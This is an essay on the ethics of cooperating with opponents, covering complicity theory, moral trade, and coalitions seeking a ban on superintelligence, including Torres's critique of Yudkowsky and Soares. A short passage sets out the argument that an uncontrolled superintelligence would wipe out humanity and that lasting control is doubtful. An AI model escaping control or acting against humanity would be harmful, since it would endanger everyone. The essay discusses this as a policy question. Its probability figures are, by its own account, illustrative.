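Catholic moral theology distinguishes formal from material cooperation in wrongdoing. A lookout who wants a burglary to succeed cooperates formally, because he shares the burglar's intention. A bus driver who takes the burglar across town cooperates only materially. Formal cooperation is always wrong. Material cooperation can be permissible if the helper's own act is not wrong in itself and the helper has a good enough reason. That reason must be stronger the worse the wrong is and the more closely the help is connected to it. Someone who breaks down the door only for a fee still acts wrongly, because breaking it down is part of the burglary.

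Suppose an efilist group offers to sign a statement calling for stricter controls on dangerous viruses, because it expects an engineered pandemic to cause great suffering and leave survivors. The other signatories would share the aim of preventing pandemics but not the group's aim of ending life, which the statement does nothing to advance. Signing it with the group is therefore not cooperation in a wrong, though there may be other reasons to avoid associating with them. Giving the group research on which viruses would leave no survivors would be very different, even if the researcher meant it only as a warning.

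The distinction doesn't say how much blame a material cooperator deserves. Chiara Lepora, a physician, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a more detailed account in their 2013 book *On Complicity and Compromise*. One of their cases concerns the refugee camps that followed the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Aid workers there fed and treated refugees while knowing that people who had organised the genocide controlled the camps and took some of the aid. Lepora and Goodin's factors combine roughly as follows:

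blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

B is the badness of the main wrong, and C is the size of the contribution, which depends on factors like how essential it is, how directly it leads to the wrong and whether the contributor can undo it. S is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. R is the contributor's responsibility, which is greater if they act voluntarily and know both that they are contributing and that the main act is wrong. On this account, sharing the purpose is blameworthy even if the help achieves nothing. But a blameworthy contribution can still be the right choice overall, as it may have been for aid workers who kept innocent people alive.

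Working at an AI company is a harder case. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon complained that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Coxon also said that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that "no one else will act responsibly" (City AM, *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*). Anthropic replied that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) and pointed to its policy on when to slow development.

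A safety researcher might stay at such a company while thinking its work has a 10% chance of killing everyone. S is zero because nobody there wants that result, but B is enormous and R is high. If the researcher's work accounts for one ten-thousandth of the danger, it adds one in 100,000 to the chance that everyone dies, which amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. If the same work also removes twice as much danger as it adds, it prevents 80,000 expected deaths on balance. The job could be indefensible or admirable depending on whether it adds or removes more danger, and the difference is too small for anyone to measure.

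The other factors are easier to judge. A researcher whom the company could quickly replace adds little danger by staying, but probably does little to reduce it either. One who can resign and speak publicly has more control over their contribution than one who has signed away the right to criticise. The excuse that someone less careful would otherwise win the race is suspect, because every company in the race can give it and only one can be the most careful.

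### Trade and compromise

People with opposed moral views can sometimes exchange favours in a way that each thinks makes the world better. Ord calls this moral trade in a 2015 article of that name. For example, a vegetarian might donate to a charity for the global poor if one of its supporters gives up meat. Two people who were about to give equal sums to opposite sides of a political campaign could instead give the money to a charity they both like.

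Pettigrew's example of two charities suggests a trade of the second kind. The Happy Future Fund works against extinction and the Quiet End Foundation works towards it, so equal donations to them cancel out. If both donors paid for the treatment of a painful disease instead, one would value the extra well-being and the other the reduced suffering, and neither would have to help the other's cause.

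Ord notes that such trades require each donor to trust that the other will keep the bargain and would have donated to the opposing charity without it. If the supporter of the Quiet End Foundation never meant to give it anything, the other donor has given up a useful donation for nothing. Being generally willing to pay people not to promote extinction would also encourage others to claim that they were about to. And if the other side planned to sterilise everyone by force, paying it to stop would be closer to paying a ransom than to making a trade.

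Compromise can also help one person who can't decide between moral views. Bostrom and Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain, so those with 30% of the seats can win concessions on what matters most under their theory by giving way on other things.

Suppose one researcher is 70% confident that posthumans shouldn't replace us, and another is 70% confident that they should. In each researcher's moral parliament, delegates for both views could support joint research into whether machines can be conscious, because the answer matters whichever view is true. They could also support research into keeping large changes reversible, because a mistake either way would be serious. They would find it harder to agree on a project to design humanity's replacement. The first researcher's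 minority, who favor replacement, might accept a ban on such work as long as it isn't permanent, while the second's minority, who oppose replacement, might insist that ordinary humans keep a place of their own. Keeping such a place would work only if humans and posthumans can coexist for a long time.

### The case for the widest coalition

The dispute has become practical in campaigns to stop superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, an online supplement, they say they will work with anyone who wants to prevent it from being built, whatever their views on AI art, drone warfare or AI in schools. They ask people who care about those issues to campaign on them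 separately. A coalition of people who agree about everything would not succeed, because too many countries have to act and too many factions disagree.

Their model for such cooperation is nuclear arms control. During the Cold War, East and West each regarded the other as a terrible threat, but they treated nuclear annihilation as a different kind of threat. They set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperated on nonproliferation treaties, while still opposing each other elsewhere.

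The analogy with Soviet and American negotiators supports cooperating with an opponent whose final goals one rejects, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to trust an ally whose goals one doesn't know. The negotiators knew that their two sides wanted different futures, and neither side asked its own citizens to take moral guidance from the other. People who join a campaign against human extinction, however, may assume that its leaders want ordinary humans to survive.

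Torres says that Yudkowsky and Soares want no such thing, in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, published in October 2025. Torres agrees with them that the race should stop and that uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, although Torres doesn't think it is close. The argument for going further is roughly this:

1. A superintelligence that nobody controls would wipe us out.
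2. One that its makers did control would be used to create the posthuman utopia that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for.
3. Posthumans would push our species aside and eventually eliminate it.
4. So *Homo sapiens* dies out either way, and nobody should ever build superintelligence.

Torres doubts that anyone could control such a system for long anyway. Torres quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says a permanent safety guarantee for software that keeps rewriting itself is like a perpetual motion machine.

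Torres has good evidence that the two sides want different bans. MIRI wrote in a footnote to a 2024 report that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic", but that humanity should build them only once it knows how to do so safely. That condition also counts against Torres's claim that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence as quickly as possible. The second and third premises are predictions that may be wrong, since a society that controlled its AI might decide against becoming posthuman, and posthumans might leave humans alone.

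For now, a temporary ban and a permanent one would require much the same treaties and inspections. The difference would matter once somebody claimed to have made superintelligence safe. Torres could therefore support a temporary ban now and oppose lifting it later, though supporting it might help establish that the ban should end at some point.

### What Yudkowsky has said about replacement

Torres's strongest evidence about final goals comes from Yudkowsky's interviews. In a discussion with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram (MLST, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*, 2024), Yudkowsky said he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism, but was "concerned that the organism won't be better". The remark suggests that he wouldn't regard the end of *Homo sapiens* as a tragedy in itself, but it leaves open whether he would accept a replacement that killed people.

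Yudkowsky went further in a remark to Faggella, the podcaster who wants a worthy successor. He said he would "ultimately make that trade-off" if giving up the whole of humanity were the one dependable means of creating superintelligences that cared about each other, were aware of the world and had fun, but he insisted that we do not face this trade-off. Torres reports this qualification and then says that Yudkowsky would "happily" make the trade if we did face it, though "happily" does not appear in the quotation.

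The qualification matters for predicting what Yudkowsky will do. He thinks building superintelligence now would kill everyone and produce nothing worthwhile, so his stated values give him every reason to oppose it. The title of his interview with Faggella, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, suggests a route that begins with improving people. But the qualification doesn't remove the moral disagreement. Anyone who thinks people have a right not to be killed should reject the trade even if it were available and certain to succeed, whereas a strict total utilitarian would have to accept it if the successors were happy and numerous enough.

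In another conversation, Yudkowsky wondered whether it would be ethical to have human children once parents could have transhuman children instead. He also imagined happy "beings of light" living in computers powered by the Sun, and said that there might be enough sentiment to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park. Torres reads this last remark as a callous proposal to get rid of us. In context, it could equally mean that people would move into the computers and preserve the Earth because they were fond of it. In the same passage, Yudkowsky sees a case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without enhanced brains, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to kill them.

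The comment about children is more troubling. Yudkowsky presents it as a question, but a society that answered it by forbidding people to have ordinary children would end our species by force, without killing anyone. Someone deciding whether to work with Yudkowsky would do better to ask about that than about the park.

Yudkowsky made all these remarks. Torres attributes the same outlook to Soares, citing only the book and the footnote in MIRI's report. This evidence shows that Soares belongs to an organisation that hopes for safe superintelligence, but not that he would make the trade Yudkowsky described.

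### The TESCREAL label

Torres often explains such views with the term "TESCREAL", which Torres coined with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four are beliefs that humans should be enhanced, that posthuman minds should spread through space and that superhuman intelligence will arrive fairly soon. The last three are communities devoted to clearer thinking, doing good effectively and the long-term future.

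In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the term “TESCREAL” can clarify things for outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to accelerate it, yet they share assumptions that most people don't, such as that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and free speech.

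Brennan mainly objects that Torres mistakes the assumptions behind a debate for a creed that everyone in it accepts. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres also treats unsettling thought experiments as evidence of what these people might do. Brennan replies that moral philosophers discuss such cases all the time, and that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, has consistently advised against taking harmful jobs. What someone says about an imaginary trade, as in Yudkowsky's case, is still some evidence of that person's values, but not of other people's.

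Brennan also objects to Torres's own proposals. Torres criticises Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would allow military strikes against countries that break it, but Torres also favours a moratorium that might be permanent. Brennan can't see how anyone would enforce such a moratorium without threatening force. The objection is fair. A permanent ban would need enforcement for at least as long as a temporary one, so Torres needs partners who can help make it work.

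Torres (2026) has since broadened the charge, arguing in *AI Safety, Explained* that the traditional aims of AI safety are "broadly pro-extinctionist". According to Torres, Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for anything that would prevent a posthuman utopia, and an "aligned" AI is one that avoids existential catastrophe, so alignment means bringing that utopia about. This may describe what some founders of the field hoped for, but many people have joined since, and an engineer can try to stop an AI from killing anyone without wanting the utopia.

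Torres also now calls TESCREAL "just a name for the Silicon Valley worldview". Used this way, the label is a poor guide to whom to work with, because it covers both people trying to stop superintelligence and people trying to build it.

### When a joint ban is worth joining

Suppose the most likely way to stop a dangerous AI project is a ban supported both by people who want humans to stay as they are and by people who hope for posthumans. Without the ban, there is a 30% chance that humans are suddenly killed, a 30% chance that they later become posthuman, and a 40% chance that they continue unchanged. With the ban, the chance that they are suddenly killed falls to 20%. But if humans survive, they have time to learn how to become posthuman, so the chance that they do rises to 50%, and the chance that they continue unchanged falls to 30%.

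Let K be how much worse sudden killing is than humans continuing unchanged, and T how much worse transformation is. On consequences alone, the ban is worth joining if

0.10 × K > 0.20 × T

or in other words if transformation is less than half as bad as sudden killing. The table applies this rule to several views, using the earlier figure of 320 billion units for what today's 8 billion people would lose if someone killed them. The last two rows give future happiness no weight, but give the survival of *Homo sapiens* a value of its own.

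| What matters | K | T | Join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being of people alive today | 320 billion | 0 | Yes |
| Total well-being, if posthumans are as happy as humans | About 8,000 trillion | 0 | Yes |
| People alive today, plus the species at 100 billion | 420 billion | 100 billion | Yes |
| People alive today, plus the species at 1 trillion | 1.32 trillion | 1 trillion | No |

For the kind of person in the last two rows, the ban is worth joining only if losing the species matters less than the early deaths of everyone alive. Someone deeply attached to humanity will find this condition hard to meet, because both outcomes end the species and the ban raises the total chance of one of them happening. But if posthumans would preserve at least half of what made humanity worth preserving, this person should join however highly they value humanity.

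Later opposition to transformation can also alter the result. Transformation takes centuries, so its opponents would have time to argue against it, whereas nobody could object after everyone was suddenly killed. If this opposition cut the extra risk of transformation from 20 percentage points to 10, the ban would be worth joining unless transformation was at least as bad as killing everyone.

The alternative might also be a different ban. Suppose a broad coalition has a 20% chance of achieving the temporary ban, while a narrower coalition has a 5% chance of achieving a permanent one that prevents just as much killing without making transformation more likely. The broad coalition is then better if

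0.20 × (0.10 × K − 0.20 × T) > 0.05 × 0.10 × K

which means that transformation must be less than three-eighths as bad as sudden killing. These probabilities are invented, but the comparison explains why Torres could reasonably refuse an alliance that somebody with the same fears about AI would join. They might disagree about how bad posthumans would be, or only about whether a permanent ban has any chance.

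### Limits on honesty, legitimacy and shared aims

Even when joining has the better consequences, partners shouldn't win each other's support by deception. A campaigner who would be content with posthuman survivors might ask for signatures against "human extinction", knowing that most signatories will take this to mean the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. That campaigner would be using the signatories for a purpose they might reject. Campaigners can avoid this by telling partners anything that would probably change their decision. Deception is also likely to damage the campaign. If it creates a 50% chance that partners find out and leave, causing the ban to fail, it halves the expected benefit.

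By this standard, Yudkowsky and Soares haven't kept a secret, since MIRI published its hopes and Yudkowsky discusses his in interviews. But few readers of a popular book will look for a footnote in a report. *Keep the Coalition Large* asks whether humanity should go extinct and be "replaced by something bleak", which doesn't tell readers what they think of a replacement that isn't bleak. A plain sentence about their hopes for posthumans would have lost them some supporters, but it would also have removed most of Torres's complaint.

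Working together can also make a partner seem more trustworthy than they are. This effect is very small when the partner is one name among a thousand, but large when they share a platform or hold a senior post. It also depends on the subject. Signing a statement about bridge repairs with an efilist wouldn't suggest that efilists are good judges of humanity's future, but appointing one to a committee on extinction risks would. Allies should stay free to criticise each other, and should do so when others might mistake their silence for agreement.

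Shared intention sets a firmer limit on cooperation. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what they intentionally do together, even if no single contribution makes a difference. Someone who signs a joint statement is therefore responsible for it even if thousands of others signed it too, but isn't responsible for every private hope of the other signatories. If a coalition for a temporary ban adopted a plan to replace ordinary humans once the ban ended, members who stayed and helped would share that aim, whatever their reasons for joining.

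Being selective about allies also has drawbacks. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written in response to an attack inspired by fear of AI, argues that a technical community sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety and anger into political action. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, condemned the attack. A movement can accept people with very different hopes for the future while excluding anyone who would use violence to achieve theirs.

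### Two coalitions

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) brought together the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, the former Democratic official Susan Rice, more than 900 other people and over 300 organisations. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the supporters include faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive groups. The declaration's 33 principles range from control of superintelligence to the addictiveness of chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against this sort of broad package, yet it attracted a very wide range of supporters.

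Its wording is much less welcoming to people who hope for posthumans. The preamble includes the complaint that an "influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". That description covers transhumanists who want to alter humanity but not replace it. Under one principle, nobody should design AI systems that deserve to be treated as persons, which would rule out the happy artificial successors Shiller wants.

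The declaration would prohibit superintelligence until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely and controllably. On the length of a ban, this is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's position than to Torres's. A supporter of a permanent ban could sign the declaration as a first step, but would have reason to say that they are signing it as one. In a poll published with the declaration, 69% of 1,004 likely American voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe.

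Signatories don't have to accept every word of the principles. The Future of Life Institute, which published them, says only that signatories agree with "the spirit of" them. The research arm of the AFL-CIO, an American union federation, also published a supplemental statement. In it, the group endorsed that spirit and the five general headings, added that work is essential to human dignity, and listed eight policies of its own. Other partners could do the same. A transhumanist might sign with a note defending voluntary enhancement, and someone who wants a permanent ban might add that they will oppose any attempt to lift it. Without such notes, it's hard to tell what any one person supports from their agreement with the "spirit" of 33 principles.

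*The MisAnthropic Statement*, from November 2026, takes the opposite approach. Its three sentences accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself calls dangerous, of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and of weakening its safety pledges. It mentions neither extinction nor posthumans. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety, which also published the 2023 statement on extinction, organised the statement, and it gained more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

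Soares and Kutz signed it, and so did Torres, a year after accusing Soares of hiding an anti-human agenda. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos, also signed. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything". Torres's signature is consistent with the criticism of Soares, because the two can object to a company's conduct together without sharing any aim for humanity's future.

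The signatories may agree on less than it seems. The statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". An accelerationist can take that to mean rules that burden smaller competitors, while the Center for AI Safety's announcement, as Constantin reports it, accuses the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills. So people who want more regulation and people who want less can sign the same sentence. That isn't deceptive if they understand the ambiguity, but they would probably disagree about any particular bill.

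It is also unclear whether the statement makes sudden killing less likely. It says Anthropic isn't a safe company but doesn't include a demand that Anthropic's rivals stop. It may reduce the danger if it makes every company more reluctant to weaken its safety pledges, but it may increase the danger if it mainly sends money and researchers to a less careful competitor. Verdon might be content with either result, while Soares would not.

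The public also has to know who is behind a coalition. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it "joined" a coalition, but wrote in its newsletter that it led the statement. The statement's website gives contact addresses at the Center for AI Safety, so nobody hid the connection, but "organised" would have been more accurate than "joined".
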